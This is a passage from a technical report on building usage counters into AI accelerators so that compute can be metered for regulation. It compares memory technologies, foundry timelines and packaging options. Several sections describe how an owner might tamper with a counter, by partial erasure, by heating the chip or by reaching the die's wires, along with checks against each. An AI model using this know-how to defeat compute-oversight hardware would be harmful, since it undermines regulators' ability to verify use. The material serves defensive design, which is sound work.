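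The array came from National Tsing Hua University and TSMC. A related master's thesis, *應用於鰭式場效電晶體邏輯製程之新型電阻式隨機選取記憶體* (潘, 2014), reports that the cells kept their data for 1,000 hours at 150 °C. eeNews Europe called the technique potentially "industry-changing", but the ReRAM that TSMC later sold is built into the chip's wiring.

Gate-insulator cells have much lower endurance than charge-trap transistors. *A 14-nm FinFET Logic CMOS Process Compatible RRAM Flash With Excellent Immunity* (2017) measured more than 400 cycles in n-type FinFETs and more than 1,000 in p-type ones, with retention of over a month at 125 °C. In later tests on the 16 nm cell, the read current in most cells fluctuated more after only 100 cycles, although heating largely reversed the effect. Work on these cells continues at older nodes. *A Logic-Compatible 2-Transistor Embedded Bipolar RRAM MACRO* presents a 28 nm version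 as a replacement for embedded flash in cars.

The storage film can also go in the connections above the transistor. Hsu, Chih and colleagues (2016) put it at the gate contact in *Gate Contact RRAM in Nano-scaled FinFET Logic Technologies*. Other designs use vias, the vertical plugs that join one wiring layer to the next. In *Self-Rectifying Twin-Bit RRAM in 3-D Interweaved Cross-Point Array*, Chen, Chin and colleagues (2015) shifted a via on a 28 nm process so that it sat between two metal lines, with a storage film on each side, and each via held two bits. Shih, Hsu and colleagues (2017) used the same idea in FinFET technology in *Twin-bit Via RRAM in 16nm FinFET Logic Technologies*.

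In *3D Stackable Via RRAM Cells by Cu BEOL Process* (2020), Lin, Lee and colleagues stacked similar cells vertically in the copper wiring of a FinFET process. National Tsing Hua University reports a density of 0.1 gigabits per square millimeter at 16 nm, with ten storage elements sharing each transistor.

A counter doesn't need that density, but a via cell might also be easier to move to a new node because its storage film doesn't depend on the shape of the transistor below. The film does depend on the metals and linings in the wiring, which also change between nodes, and a deliberately misplaced via would normally break the foundry's layout rules. No foundry or memory designer appears to sell either gate-insulator or via ReRAM on a FinFET process.

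### How many cells an hourly counter needs

Each word in the ring takes 28 cells, 16 for the count and 12 for checks. An hourly counter makes about 43,800 writes in five years, so the number of words needed is 43,800 divided by the cell's cycle limit, rounded up.

| Cell | Cycles shown | Words in the ring | Storage cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge-trap transistor, 14 nm | 10,000 | 5 | 140 |
| Charge-trap transistor, 7 nm | about 3,000 | 15 | 420 |
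| Gate-insulator ReRAM, 14 nm, p-type | over 1,000 | 44 | 1,232 |
| Gate-insulator ReRAM, 14 nm, n-type | over 400 | 110 | 3,080 |

A cautious designer would not use all 10,000 cycles of an unqualified cell. With a tenfold margin, the 14 nm charge-trap counter would need 44 words, or 1,232 cells. These cells would take about 0.005 square millimeters at the density Khan and colleagues predicted for their memory, 256 kilobits per square millimeter. Control circuits would take up a larger share of such a small block, but even ten times the area would be negligible on an accelerator.

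Without STAR, at 15 cycles per word, the ring would need about 2,920 words and 82,000 cells. Rewriting would then be pointless, because the same count needs only a little over half as many one-time bits. STAR makes even a count every minute feasible, using 263 words of 34 bits, or about 9,000 cells, before any safety margin.

Writing takes far more energy than it does in ReRAM. Khan used 10-millisecond pulses in some 22 nm tests and measured a peak power of about 4 milliwatts. At that power, one pulse to each of 28 cells would use about 1.1 millijoules, roughly 60,000 times what Levy and colleagues' ReRAM block uses to write a 48-bit word. Shorter pulses would use less energy, but an on-chip capacitor probably could not store enough to finish a write after a power cut.

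The controller could instead save the next value before each hour of computing and unlock the accelerator only after reading the value back. An owner who cut the power early would then lose the rest of a paid-for hour.

### Could an owner lower the count by partly erasing it?

A partly erased charge-trap cell can read as the opposite bit, so partial erasure can change the count in a poorly designed counter. The cell's threshold voltage varies continuously. Khan moved it up and down over a range of about 200 millivolts in steps of roughly 2 millivolts, 1,000 times. *MXFormer* (2026), an AI accelerator design, relies on this precision to store a five-bit weight in each transistor. A digital memory typically separates its two states by only 100 to 120 millivolts, so removing about half the charge is enough to make a bit unreliable.

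Suppose a programmed cell represents a 1 and the count stands at 33,000 hours. If the cell for the highest bit loses its charge, the count drops by 32,768, to 232. Having a programmed cell represent a 0 instead prevents this, because losing charge can then only turn zeros into ones, which increases the count.

The controller can detect the change by using five of the 12 check bits to store the number of zeros in the count. Charge loss can only reduce the actual number of zeros and increase the stored number, so the two stop matching however many cells have discharged. This check also catches a write or erase interrupted by a power cut, because an unfinished operation leaves too many ones. Automatic error correction could undermine the check by changing a damaged word into a different valid one, so a second copy of each word would be safer.

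A damaged word could still cause the controller to use an older one. At most one word should ever be incomplete, so the controller should stop the accelerator if it finds two or more. Each word also needs its own row in the array, because erasing one cell with STAR can remove charge from other cells in the same row.

Heating the chip could remove charge without using the erase circuit. Given the cell's measured energy barrier of 1.85 electronvolts, the charge loss projected for ten years at 125 °C would take about five months at 150 °C, 17 hours at 200 °C and less than two hours at 225 °C. An oven would discharge cells throughout the array, which the checks above should detect. Lowering the count without detection would also require adding charge to selected cells.

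The one-time version of the memory has the same weakness, because its charge escapes over about the same energy barrier. Its bits are permanent only because the product has no erase circuit. Unlike a blown fuse or a broken magnetic junction, a programmed charge-trap transistor can return to its original state.

### Below 7 nm

There seems to be no published endurance rating for any of these rewritable cells at 5 nm or below, and the 7 nm charge-trap results are preliminary. Khan notes that the gap between the two states shrinks as transistors get smaller, so a little charge left over after each erase takes up more of that gap. Fins already made conventional erasing less effective than on flat transistors.

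Nanosheet transistors, which replace FinFETs at about 2 nm, may need a different erase method. A fin on an ordinary wafer is attached to the silicon below, and STAR uses that connection for both the heating current and the erase voltage. The gate surrounds a nanosheet channel, which has no direct connection to the substrate. Heating the channel with its own current would require a positive gate voltage, which traps electrons instead of releasing them. Programming might be easier, though, because nanosheets lose heat more slowly. There seem to be no published measurements of programming or erasing on nanosheets.

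Because the cells need no special processing, a foundry could test them on an ordinary trial wafer. If it cycled 3,000 cells to the required limit and none failed, it could be 95% confident that the failure rate was below about one in a thousand. At one in a thousand, about 3% of 28-bit words would contain a bad cell, so the counter would still need spare words or a second copy.

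## Will foundry MRAM or ReRAM reach the processes used for AI accelerators?

Samsung plans to offer MRAM at 5 nm in 2027, and many accelerators now in data centers belong to that process generation. But the newest accelerators have moved to 3 nm and 2 nm, and no foundry seems to have announced embedded MRAM or ReRAM for either. If embedded memory keeps trailing logic by as much as it has so far, it will reach each process after the leading accelerator designs have moved to a newer one.

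### Which processes accelerators use

TSMC makes Nvidia's H100 and Blackwell accelerators on custom versions of its 5 nm family, called 4N and 4NP. Their successor, Rubin, uses 3 nm. AMD's MI350 series stacks 3 nm compute dies on 6 nm dies that handle communication, and its MI455X combines 2 nm and 3 nm dies. Google generally doesn't name the process behind its TPUs. Huawei is several years behind because US export controls cut it off from TSMC. The Chinese foundry SMIC makes Huawei's Ascend chips, and outside analysts think it uses a 7 nm-class process.

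After Rubin, Nvidia is expected to move to A16, TSMC's 1.6 nm-class process. Kuai Keji (2026), in *英伟达加速推进下代芯片架构*, cites supply-chain sources who expect an A16 accelerator called Feynman in the second half of 2028. That is weaker evidence than a company roadmap, but it fits TSMC's plans. According to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026), N2, A14 and A13 are now mainly for phones and PCs, while A16 and its successor A12 are for AI and other high-performance computing.

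Published dates for A16 differ by up to a year. A TSMC paper summarized in *Technical Highlights from the 2026 Symposium on VLSI Technology and Circuits* (2026) gives the fourth quarter of 2026 for mass production. 황 (2026), in *TSMC, 1.6나노 A16 개발·검증 성공⋯4분기 양산 전망*, repeated that date in August and added that TSMC had finished developing and verifying the process. But Kevin Zhang, a TSMC senior vice president, told reporters in April that A16 would be ready for production in 2026 and that volume production would probably begin in 2027, depending on customers. Zhang's distinction between readiness and volume production explains the discrepancy, since a foundry can make a process available months before any customer orders wafers in quantity. The dates for older nodes below refer to volume production, so 2027 is the comparable year for A16.

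| Process | Logic in volume production | Accelerators | Embedded MRAM | Embedded ReRAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 and 12 nm | 2015 and 2017 | older models, such as Nvidia's V100 | TSMC 16 nm qualified; 12 nm in development | TSMC 12 nm qualified for consumer products |
| 8 to 6 nm | 2017 to 2020 | Huawei Ascend; AMD's communication dies | Samsung 8 nm, one known customer tape-out | TSMC 6 nm in development |
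| 5 nm family | 2020 | Nvidia H100 and Blackwell | Samsung planned for 2027; TSMC in development, no date | none announced |
| 3 nm | 2022 | Nvidia Rubin, AMD MI350 | none announced | none announced |
| 2 nm | 2025 | AMD MI455X | none announced | none announced |
| A16 | 2027 | Nvidia Feynman (expected) | none announced | none announced |

Huawei's accelerators are made at the process node closest to that of an existing embedded memory, Samsung's 8 nm MRAM. But SMIC makes Huawei's chips, and a memory process doesn't transfer from one foundry to another. SMIC seems to have announced nothing comparable. Nvidia and AMD have the same problem at 5 nm, where Samsung has a target date for MRAM but TSMC makes the accelerators.

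### How far memory trails logic

TSMC began volume production of 16 nm logic in 2015 and qualified its 16 nm MRAM in 2025, a lag of ten years. At 5 nm, both TSMC and Samsung began logic production in 2020. If Samsung meets its 2027 target for 5 nm MRAM, its lag will be seven years. TSMC's lag already exceeds six years, and the company has given no date for its 5 nm memory. The other FinFET memories are Samsung's 8 nm MRAM, with a lag of nine years, and TSMC's 12 nm ReRAM, with a lag of eight.

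Seven and ten years therefore make reasonable bounds for a projection.

| Process | Logic in volume production | Memory after seven years | Memory after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 nm | 2022 | 2029 | 2032 |
| 2 nm | 2025 | 2032 | 2035 |
| A16 | 2027 | 2034 | 2037 |

These dates are for the memory, and a chip that uses it could take another year or more. Among Nvidia's flagship designs, the H100 reached customers two years after 5 nm logic entered volume production, Blackwell four years after 5 nm, and Rubin four years after 3 nm. Designers have to choose a process well before a product ships, so for an accelerator like Rubin to include MRAM, the memory would have to be in the foundry's design files about two years after the logic, instead of seven.

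The gap will widen if TSMC introduces a new process for AI every two years, as Tom's Hardware describes. By 2034, the earliest projected date for embedded nonvolatile memory on A16, the leading accelerators could be three generations past A16.

### Could the lag shrink?

The drop in the lag from ten years at 16 nm to seven at 5 nm is weak evidence of a trend, because the two figures come from different companies and the second is based on a plan. Samsung said in 2024 that its 8 nm MRAM was almost finished, then took nearly two more years to reach production yields. A similar delay at 5 nm would make the lag about nine years.

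A better technical reason to expect some improvement is that the storage films sit in the wiring, so a foundry can apply much of what it learned at 16 nm to a smaller node. It can also skip nodes. TSMC's MRAM versions run from 22 nm to 16, 12 and 5 nm, and it has announced none at 7 nm. If TSMC also skipped 3 nm, a 2 nm version might come sooner, but 3 nm accelerators would never get a version for their process.

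TSMC has also let customers start earlier by giving them preliminary design files. Carmakers' chip suppliers used these files to begin designing for its automotive 3 nm process in 2023, three years before the process entered production (TSMC, 2026). A memory could be released early in the same way, but this would help only designers willing to commit to an unfinished memory, which is a lot to ask of a company whose next product depends on the chip.

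TSMC's own announcements give little sign that development is speeding up. LaPedus's *5 Takeaways From TSMC's Technology Symposium* listed 12 nm and 5 nm MRAM and 7 nm and 6 nm ReRAM as research and development projects in 2025. TSMC's annual report for that year still lists both MRAM versions and the 6 nm ReRAM as in development, and adds no smaller node.

TSMC appears to have the money to add embedded memory to an advanced process. In the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), it set its capital budget for the year at 60 to 64 billion dollars, with 70% to 80% for advanced logic and about 10% for specialty technologies, the category that includes embedded memory. The specialty share is around 6 billion dollars, though it also has to cover radio, display, power and image-sensor processes. On the same call, chief executive C.C. Wei said that developing a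 process such as A14, building the factories and ramping up production now takes five to seven years. Adding a memory to an existing process should take less time, because it needs no new transistor and perhaps no new factory, but TSMC would first have to decide to start.

### A memory qualified for one version of a node

"5 nm" covers a family of processes. TSMC lists N5, N5P, N4, N4P, N4C, N4X (tuned for maximum clock speed) and N5A (for automotive chips). They differ in transistor options, wire dimensions and permitted voltages. Nvidia's 4N and 4NP are further variants. A foundry qualifies a memory for a particular combination of transistors and wiring, and must repeat at least some of the tests when either changes.

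Even a small shrink could make MRAM more likely to lose data. TSMC's A13 is a copy of A14 at 97% of the original dimensions, which reduces area by about 6%. Logic designs can move across with little work. Suppose a foundry shrank an MRAM junction in the same way and its energy barrier fell in proportion to its area. A cell's *D* would fall from 54, the value that gave a one-in-a-million chance of a flip in ten years, to about 51, and its chance of flipping would rise about 25-fold. The foundry could avoid this by keeping the junction at its old size, but then it would have to fit an unshrunk cell between shrunken wires and test the result.

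Samsung's 5 nm MRAM is aimed at cars. It would probably be reliable enough for an accelerator, because the cells work at up to 150 °C and automotive tests are strict. But an accelerator maker would have to adopt the automotive process along with the memory, while an accelerator needs fast transistors, many wiring layers and large built-in capacitors to steady its power supply.

Foundries also release automotive versions of their processes late. TSMC's automotive 3 nm process entered production in 2026, four years after the original, and TSMC expects to qualify the automotive 2 nm version in 2028. If a foundry waited for the automotive version before adding memory, the memory's own delay would come on top of that wait. TSMC describes its 5 nm project as "high-speed MRAM" and uses the automotive label only for 12 nm, so it may be developing the 5 nm memory on a version closer to the one accelerators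 use.

### Heat and backside power

Building the wiring layers above a memory heats it, which is why Samsung had to change the free layer in its MRAM at 8 nm. The copper wiring already in place limits these later steps to about 400 °C. A large accelerator usually has more wiring layers than a microcontroller, so MRAM junctions near the bottom would spend longer at high temperature.

A usage counter could avoid much of this by placing its junctions near the top of the stack, where fewer hot processing steps follow and each junction has more room. A dense memory needs its junctions lower, where the wires are finest. Even if every cell took up 100 times the area of Samsung's 8 nm cell, the 2,560-bit ring would need only about 0.004 square millimeters. But foundries develop memories for customers who want megabits, and nobody seems to be designing one for a few thousand bits.

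Heat is a similar problem for ferroelectric memory. The VLSI Symposium's highlights describe capacitors with a 3 nm ferroelectric film that switch at 0.4 to 0.5 volts, low enough for the newest transistors. The researchers, from universities and an institute in Singapore and China, heated the film to 450 °C, so a foundry would have to lower that temperature or form the film before adding the copper wiring.

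In earlier processes, power wires share the front of the chip with signal wires. A16 moves the power wires to the back and connects them directly to each transistor's source and drain. To do this, the factory finishes the front, bonds that side to a supporting wafer, turns the assembly over, grinds away most of the original silicon and builds contacts and metal layers on the exposed surface. Any memory in the front wiring also has to survive these steps.

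The memory would also be more exposed to heat in the finished chip. Power now enters from the back, so the front faces the cooler, and most of the transistors' heat has to leave through the front wiring, where the memory sits. In the earlier retention table, going from 85 °C to 105 °C made a flip about 17 times more likely.

Backside power does help memory by freeing space in the front wiring. TSMC also kept the front of A16 close to that of N2P, an improved version of its 2 nm process. According to 李's *专为AI高性能计算设计，台积电1.6nm级A16工艺目标Q4量产*, TSMC did this so that customers would not have to rework their existing designs much. A memory would still have to be developed for 2 nm first, but a version for N2P might then carry over to A16 with moderate changes if it tolerates the extra processing and heat.

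ReRAM's simpler film may tolerate heat better than a magnetic junction, but its higher write voltages are a bigger obstacle at small nodes. This may be one reason TSMC's announced ReRAM versions stop at 6 nm while its MRAM projects extend to 5 nm.

### What a thousand cells would cost

A thousand of Samsung's 8 nm MRAM cells, at 0.017 square micrometers each, cover 17 square micrometers. A large accelerator die covers about 800 square millimeters, or 47 million times as much. If a foundry charged only for cell area, the counter would cost almost nothing.

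The two to five masks that MRAM adds apply to the entire wafer, as they do with flash. The factory deposits the magnetic films everywhere, etches them away except where a chip needs junctions, and polishes the surface flat. Each step can leave particles or scratches on parts of the die outside the memory.

A common model gives the share of dies without a fatal defect as

*Y* = exp(−*A* × *d*),

where *A* is the die's area and *d* is the number of fatal defects per unit of area. Assume that the memory steps add 0.005 defects per square centimeter. This number is an illustration, since foundries don't publish such figures. For a die of 8 square centimeters, the extra factor is exp(−8 × 0.005) = exp(−0.04), or 0.961. The maker would lose about 4% of the dies that would otherwise have worked. A microcontroller of 0.2 square centimeters would lose only 0.1% under the same assumption, which helps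 explain why embedded memory has been easier to justify in small chips.

The 4% loss is probably too high for a real accelerator with this defect rate, because accelerators consist largely of repeated units and makers sell chips with some of those units switched off. If a defect is fatal in only a quarter of the area, the loss falls to 1%.

The cost of a lost die depends on whether the maker can replace it. Suppose, for illustration, that a good die costs 500 dollars to make and goes into an accelerator that sells for 30,000 dollars. When wafers are plentiful, a 4% loss adds about 20 dollars to the cost of each good die. When wafers are scarce, each lost die means a lost sale, so the same 4% loss removes up to 1,200 dollars of revenue per accelerator.

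Wafers are scarce now. In *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), an account of TSMC's October earnings call, Wei describes adding 3 nm factories in Taiwan, Arizona and Japan and converting 5 nm equipment to make 3 nm chips. A customer waiting for capacity has little reason to accept extra manufacturing steps for a feature its buyers don't want. TSMC would also need equipment to deposit and etch magnetic materials in each factory that offered MRAM, and would have to keep those materials away from the transistor lines, which they would contaminate.

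Counters would still be affordable. Even the loss of 1,200 dollars is 4% of the assumed price, and a government could make the industry bear it by requiring counters in every accelerator. Such a rule would give foundries a reason to start developing the memory, but development would still take time. If it took five years, a project that began in 2027 would deliver its first memory in 2032.

### Could demand for dense memory pay for it?

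If accelerator makers adopted MRAM for another purpose, adding a counter would cost almost nothing. They would already have paid for the masks, the equipment and the lost dies, and the counter would need only a small part of an existing array and its own control circuit.

TSMC's 2025 annual report gives this argument some support, because it lists data centers among the intended uses of its 12 nm and 5 nm MRAM. But the report puts "data centers and communication equipment" in a single item covering both memories, so it could be referring to network chips or to the small controllers that manage servers. TSMC has a commercial reason to serve data centers. High-performance computing brought in 68% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, compared with 4% each from cars and connected devices, the main markets for its embedded memories so far.

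The case for MRAM is clearer in small AI chips. Semicon Leaders Asia's *SEMIFIVE and ICY Tech Achieve Tape-Out of 8nm eMRAM-Based Edge AI SoC* (2026) explains that an MRAM cell is smaller than an SRAM cell, so more data fits in the same area. MRAM also uses no power to hold data, which suits a robot or laptop that keeps a fixed AI model on the chip and runs it occasionally.

This advantage nearly disappears against the newest SRAM. Samsung's 8 nm MRAM cell would allow about 59 megabits per square millimeter if cells filled the whole area. If they fill two-thirds of a real block, which is a plausible assumption, the density is about 39 megabits per square millimeter. In June 2026, TSMC reported 37.4 megabits per square millimeter for complete SRAM blocks on its 2 nm process. A 5 nm MRAM might be denser than the 8 nm version, although the second transistor in Samsung's 5 nm cell adds area.

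MRAM also can't replace SRAM for its main use in an accelerator, holding data that changes constantly. At the best endurance reported earlier, 10¹² writes, a word rewritten every microsecond would wear out in about 12 days.

Model weights are a better match because they change rarely, but data-center models are too large. One gigabyte of weights would need 136 square millimeters of 8 nm MRAM cells, a sixth of a large die. Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra has 288 gigabytes of memory in separate stacks beside its compute dies. Some inference chips, such as Groq's, keep weights in on-chip SRAM and spread a large model across many chips. Their makers are the most likely data-center customers for embedded MRAM because they would benefit directly from lower standby power.

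TSMC is developing other ways to meet the same demand. It is bonding wafers of DRAM, the main memory of ordinary computers, directly to logic wafers, and describes the result as suitable for AI chips and data centers. The version with 55 nm logic is in production, and 6 nm and 3 nm versions are in development. This adds far more memory than MRAM could and puts no new films in the logic wiring. In June, TSMC also presented a 2 nm design for computing inside memory, which uses SRAM. Neither DRAM nor SRAM keeps its contents without power, so an accelerator maker who chose them would get the dense memory it wanted but would still have nowhere to keep a count when the power is off.

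The demand argument is therefore fairly strong for robots, cars and PCs but weak for the largest data-center accelerators. Even if one accelerator maker adopted MRAM, the others would not benefit, because embedded memory is an option that each customer orders and pays for. A treaty or regulation would need counters in every maker's accelerators.

On present evidence, a leading accelerator is unlikely to have a counter in MRAM or ReRAM on its compute die before the early 2030s. At 5 nm, the memory could be ready in time for cheaper or older designs still on sale, especially if TSMC's high-speed version proves compatible with the processes Nvidia has used. ReRAM may have an earlier opportunity in the 6 nm dies beneath the compute dies of AMD's MI350 accelerators, since TSMC is already developing ReRAM for 6 nm.

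## Could a memory die from an older process sit inside the accelerator package?

Some dies in an accelerator package already come from older processes than the compute die. A counter could therefore use memory that foundries sell today, without waiting for MRAM or ReRAM at 3 nm and below. The most practical version is a small security die with 40 or 28 nm flash or ReRAM, which would add very roughly 20 dollars to the cost of an accelerator. Adding the counter to a die that the package already needs would avoid the extra die, but most of those dies are moving to processes that have no rewritable nonvolatile memory.

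### What the package contains

The lowest layer is the substrate, a stiff board of plastic and copper that carries power and slower signals. Solder balls underneath join it to the server's circuit board. The interposer, a thinner layer with much denser wiring, sits on the substrate. The compute dies and memory stacks sit side by side on the interposer, and a cooler presses on them from above.

Microsoft's Maia 200 is a simple example, with one large 3 nm compute die and six memory stacks. *ISSCC 2026* (Ahmad, Wong and Nishball, 2026) likens its layout to the H100's. Other major accelerators split their computing across two, four or eight dies.

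Each stack is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a pile of DRAM dies on a base die that carries signals between them and the processor. TechInsights' *High Bandwidth Memory in NVIDIA HGX B300* describes a 36-gigabyte Micron stack with 12 DRAM dies. Memory companies used to make the base die on the same process as the DRAM. Samsung and SK hynix switched to logic processes for HBM4, the newest generation.

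TSMC sells three kinds of interposer under the name CoWoS. CoWoS-S is a slab of silicon with wiring on it, and CoWoS-R replaces the silicon with layers of copper wiring in polymer. CoWoS-L adds small silicon bridges to such layers where two dies need denser connections. An ordinary interposer or bridge has no transistors, so a foundry can make it with much older equipment than a compute die requires.

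Packages are growing quickly. Their size is measured in reticles, and one reticle is the largest area a lithography machine can print at once, about 858 square millimeters. TSMC has made 3.5-reticle CoWoS-L packages since 2024 and, according to Tom's Hardware, plans packages of more than 14 reticles with 24 memory stacks by 2029.

Chipmakers already combine dies from different processes in one package. AMD's MI350 accelerators have 3 nm compute dies on top of 6 nm input-output dies, and some of its earlier server processors paired 7 nm compute dies with a 14 nm input-output die from GlobalFoundries. The Rebel100, an accelerator from the South Korean startup Rebellions, has silicon capacitors beside each memory stack to steady the power supply. A counter die would be another small part in the package, like these capacitors.

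| Host for the counter | Process | Rewritable memory on that process |
|---|---|---|
| Dedicated security die | 40 or 28 nm | flash and ReRAM in production |
| Input-output die | 6 nm in AMD's MI350 | ReRAM in development |
| Memory base die | 12 nm at SK hynix, 4 nm at Samsung | ReRAM at 12 nm, unconfirmed for base dies |
| Active silicon bridge | not disclosed | none demonstrated |

### A dedicated security die

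A security die would need nonvolatile memory, a small controller, encryption circuits, a random number generator and a serial port. The chips in bank cards have all of these. Their makers also sell them as unpackaged dies, because card factories mount them in their own thin modules. An accelerator maker might be able to adapt an existing design, although a new arrangement of contact pads would still need testing.

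SST's 28 nm flash or TSMC's 22 nm ReRAM could store a count in the 64-word ring every minute for five years. TSMC's 16 nm MRAM would be sturdier. Ahmad and colleagues report that it holds data for 20 years at 150 °C and that its hard error rate stays below 0.01 parts per million after a million write cycles at −40 °C. The smallest block TSMC offers is 8 megabits, over 3,000 times the size of the 2,560-bit ring, but it would take up only half a square millimeter at the reported density of 16 megabits per square millimeter.

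The main advantage of a separate die is that it doesn't depend on who makes the accelerator. Nvidia, AMD and Google could all use the same one, and a regulator would have one counter design to inspect instead of one for each foundry and node. Huawei could use a similar die made in China, where several foundries already make microcontrollers with embedded flash.

The drawback of a separate die is that an owner might reach its wires, so the accelerator has to authenticate the die cryptographically. It must also be designed not to run without a valid response, because none of its ordinary functions depend on the counter.

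### Processors packaged with separate flash

In about 2017, SST proposed packaging car processors with a separate flash die, and Tiwari told Semiconductor Engineering to expect SuperFlash from the 28 or 40 nm generation in such products. The car industry has since relied heavily on new embedded memories instead. One likely reason is that a car controller runs its program directly from the memory, so it would lose time on every fetch from another die. A usage counter would lose almost no time, because it reads only a few words at power-on and occasionally writes one.

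Cheap microcontrollers are a better commercial precedent. Espressif sells versions of its ESP32 wireless chips with a separate flash die in the package, and Raspberry Pi's RP2354 has two megabytes of flash stacked the same way. These parts sell for around a dollar, so the extra die and its assembly cannot cost much. But they use ordinary packages, and a bad connection in one would not ruin thousands of dollars' worth of other silicon.

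### An input-output die

Input-output dies manage the traffic between compute dies, memory and the outside world, so they are a natural place to both measure and record use. TSMC is developing ReRAM for 6 nm, the process used for the two input-output dies in AMD's MI355X. But AMD's MI455X combines 2 nm and 3 nm dies. The 3 nm dies probably took over the input-output work, in which case AMD's leading accelerators will have left 6 nm before the ReRAM is ready. The MI355X's input-output dies also lie under its compute dies, where a memory would need to tolerate a lot of heat.

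A smaller input-output die at the edge of the package would be a better candidate. Rebellions designed the Rebel100 to accept such additions. Each of its four compute dies has three ports that follow UCIe, an open standard for connecting chiplets. The current product uses two, and the third can connect to a chiplet that adds Ethernet networking.

Such a chiplet does not need the newest transistors. Ahmad and colleagues describe an Intel UCIe link that carries 48 gigabits a second on each of 16 lanes, across up to 30 mm of ordinary substrate. Intel made the test chip on a 22 nm process. Intel declared MRAM and ReRAM ready for production on its 22 nm FinFET process in 2019, so a fast input-output die with its own rewritable memory looks technically feasible, provided the link and the memory can use the same version of the process. The foundry that made the 14 nm input-output dies in AMD's server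 processors now markets rewritable charge-trap memory at 14 and 12 nm, so it may offer another match.

### The base die of a memory stack

The base die is an appealing place for the counter because the accelerator can't use the HBM stack without that die. HBM also has a slow test port, separate from its main data connections, that could carry the counter's messages.

DIGITIMES reported in April 2026, citing Korean media, that SK hynix's HBM4 uses a 12 nm base die from TSMC. TSMC has qualified ReRAM at 12 nm, so the base die might be able to include it.

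Neither company appears to have said so, and this answer is an inference. TSMC qualified the ReRAM on N12e, a low-leakage member of its 12 nm family. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to build base dies for HBM4 memory* (2024) names a different member, 12FFC+, for the base die. The two processes are probably similar enough for TSMC to adapt the memory, particularly as TSMC lists memory controllers among the products that use N12e. But TSMC would have to repeat some of the reliability tests, and the existing qualification covers only consumer products.

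Conditions are also harsher in a base die than in a consumer chip. Vertical copper connections run through it, the factory grinds it very thin, and its heat has to escape upward through a dozen or more DRAM dies. SK hynix would also have to pay for the ReRAM steps on every base-die wafer, even though an accelerator with eight stacks needs only one counter.

Base die supply is another problem. Samsung uses a 4 nm base die (Samsung, 2026), and Micron makes its own on an in-house process, according to Ahmad and colleagues. Accelerator makers often buy memory from more than one company. If only SK hynix's stacks included a counter, an accelerator maker would have to buy all its memory from SK hynix to have a counter in every accelerator.

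The 12 nm base die is also unlikely to remain the standard. TrendForce's *SK hynix Reportedly Weighs TSMC 3nm for HBM4E Logic Dies* (2026) reports that SK hynix may skip to 3 nm for the next generation. Samsung plans a 2 nm base die for HBM5 because faster memory makes power and heat harder to manage, according to *Samsung to use 2nm process for HBM5 base die* (Wang, 2026). *Samsung reportedly taps TSMC for custom HBM base dies* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Micron has confirmed TSMC will make its next base die. The 12 nm version could still last a while in cheaper products, since standard HBM4E should be able to reuse HBM4 base dies, according to Tom's Hardware's *HBM undergoes major architectural shakeup as TSMC and GUC detail HBM4*.

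Custom memory changes who controls the base die. Memory companies design the base die of standard HBM (郑, 2026, *英伟达要生产定制化NVHBM*), and the memory controller sits on the accelerator's die. Nvidia's NVHBM moves the company's own controller into the base die, and Nvidia says its future GPUs will use the same technology. According to 郑, Nvidia has reportedly asked all three memory companies to use a 3 nm base die from TSMC. Samsung declined to comment.

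Every read and write would then pass through a controller Nvidia designed, which would be a good place for a meter. Rewritable nonvolatile memory is not available at 3 nm, but eMemory's one-time programmable memory works on N3P, the version of 3 nm that Tom's Hardware names for custom base dies. That memory could hold an hourly count if the chip can program it in the field. An N3P compute die could use the same memory directly, so the base die would help mainly when the compute die is on 2 nm or A16.

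### An active silicon bridge

The bridges in today's CoWoS-L packages contain wires and sometimes capacitors. At the 2026 ISSCC chip conference, TSMC's packaging engineers presented an active bridge, which also contains transistors. The long, thin wires of a passive bridge weaken fast signals, so the dies at each end need strong transmitters and sensitive receivers. TSMC's active bridge has small repeaters along the wires. In each repeater, a capacitor passes only the signal's rises and falls, and an amplifier with positive and negative feedback rebuilds the full signal from them.

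This allows simpler circuits on the compute die. It also reduced the interface's depth from 1,043 micrometers to 850. Ahmad and colleagues report that the repeaters use 0.07 picojoules per bit, which comes to about 0.3 watts for 128 lanes at 32 gigabits a second. They expect designers of future accelerators to adopt active bridges and note that TSMC's test package resembles AMD's MI450.

The signals need only the top two metal layers of the bridge, which leaves the rest for other circuits, possibly including a counter. The bridge can also contain deep trench capacitors, narrow pits in the silicon that hold a lot of charge for their area. Levy and colleagues' ReRAM needed 19 nanojoules to write a word. To supply that energy while falling from 1.0 to 0.8 volts, a capacitor would need about 0.1 microfarads, not counting losses in the charge pump. Deep trench capacitors covering roughly a square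 millimeter should provide that much.

An owner could not simply remove such a bridge, because the compute die would lose its connection to another die. But putting nonvolatile memory in one is only a research option for now. TSMC has not shown it and does not appear to have named the process it uses to make the bridges. The foundry could probably add its existing ReRAM if that process is 28 or 22 nm, but it would have no nonvolatile memory to add at 7 nm. The bridge also lies directly beneath the edges of hot dies, and it can tolerate few extra manufacturing defects because it has to connect those dies reliably.

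### Connecting the counter die

A counter exchanges very little data. Each update might take a 64-byte message, which has room for the count, a random number and a cryptographic signature or similar code. A simple serial link at 10 megabits a second would send that in about 51 microseconds. UCIe would also work, and might be convenient if the compute die had a spare port, but most of its bandwidth would go unused.

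The slow link needs only a handful of connections for data, timing and power, compared with the 2,048 data connections of an HBM4 stack. Fewer connections take up less of the compute die's edge, where space is scarcest. NVIDIA promotes NVHBM partly by arguing that a narrower memory interface frees room for computing.

The counter die itself can sit further away. A die 2 mm on each side would cover about 0.1% of a 3.5-reticle interposer. It could also go on the substrate beside the interposer, where designers commonly mount capacitors. Accelerator makers would probably prefer the substrate because it costs less, although an attacker could reach its wires more easily.

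### Heat during assembly and use

Assembly exposes the dies to solder heat several times, as the factory attaches them to the interposer, the interposer to the substrate and the finished package to a board. The last step commonly peaks at around 245 to 260 °C. Any keys or serial numbers that the supplier has already written must survive this heat, but the count need not, because it can start from zero afterward.

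By the formula given earlier, an MRAM cell with a barrier of 1.67 electronvolts has about a 5-in-a-million chance of flipping during 30 seconds at 260 °C. About one die in 800 would have an error in a 256-bit key, which error correction could repair. The true rate would be higher because magnets weaken at high temperature, but TSMC's 16 nm test chip passed a reflow test.

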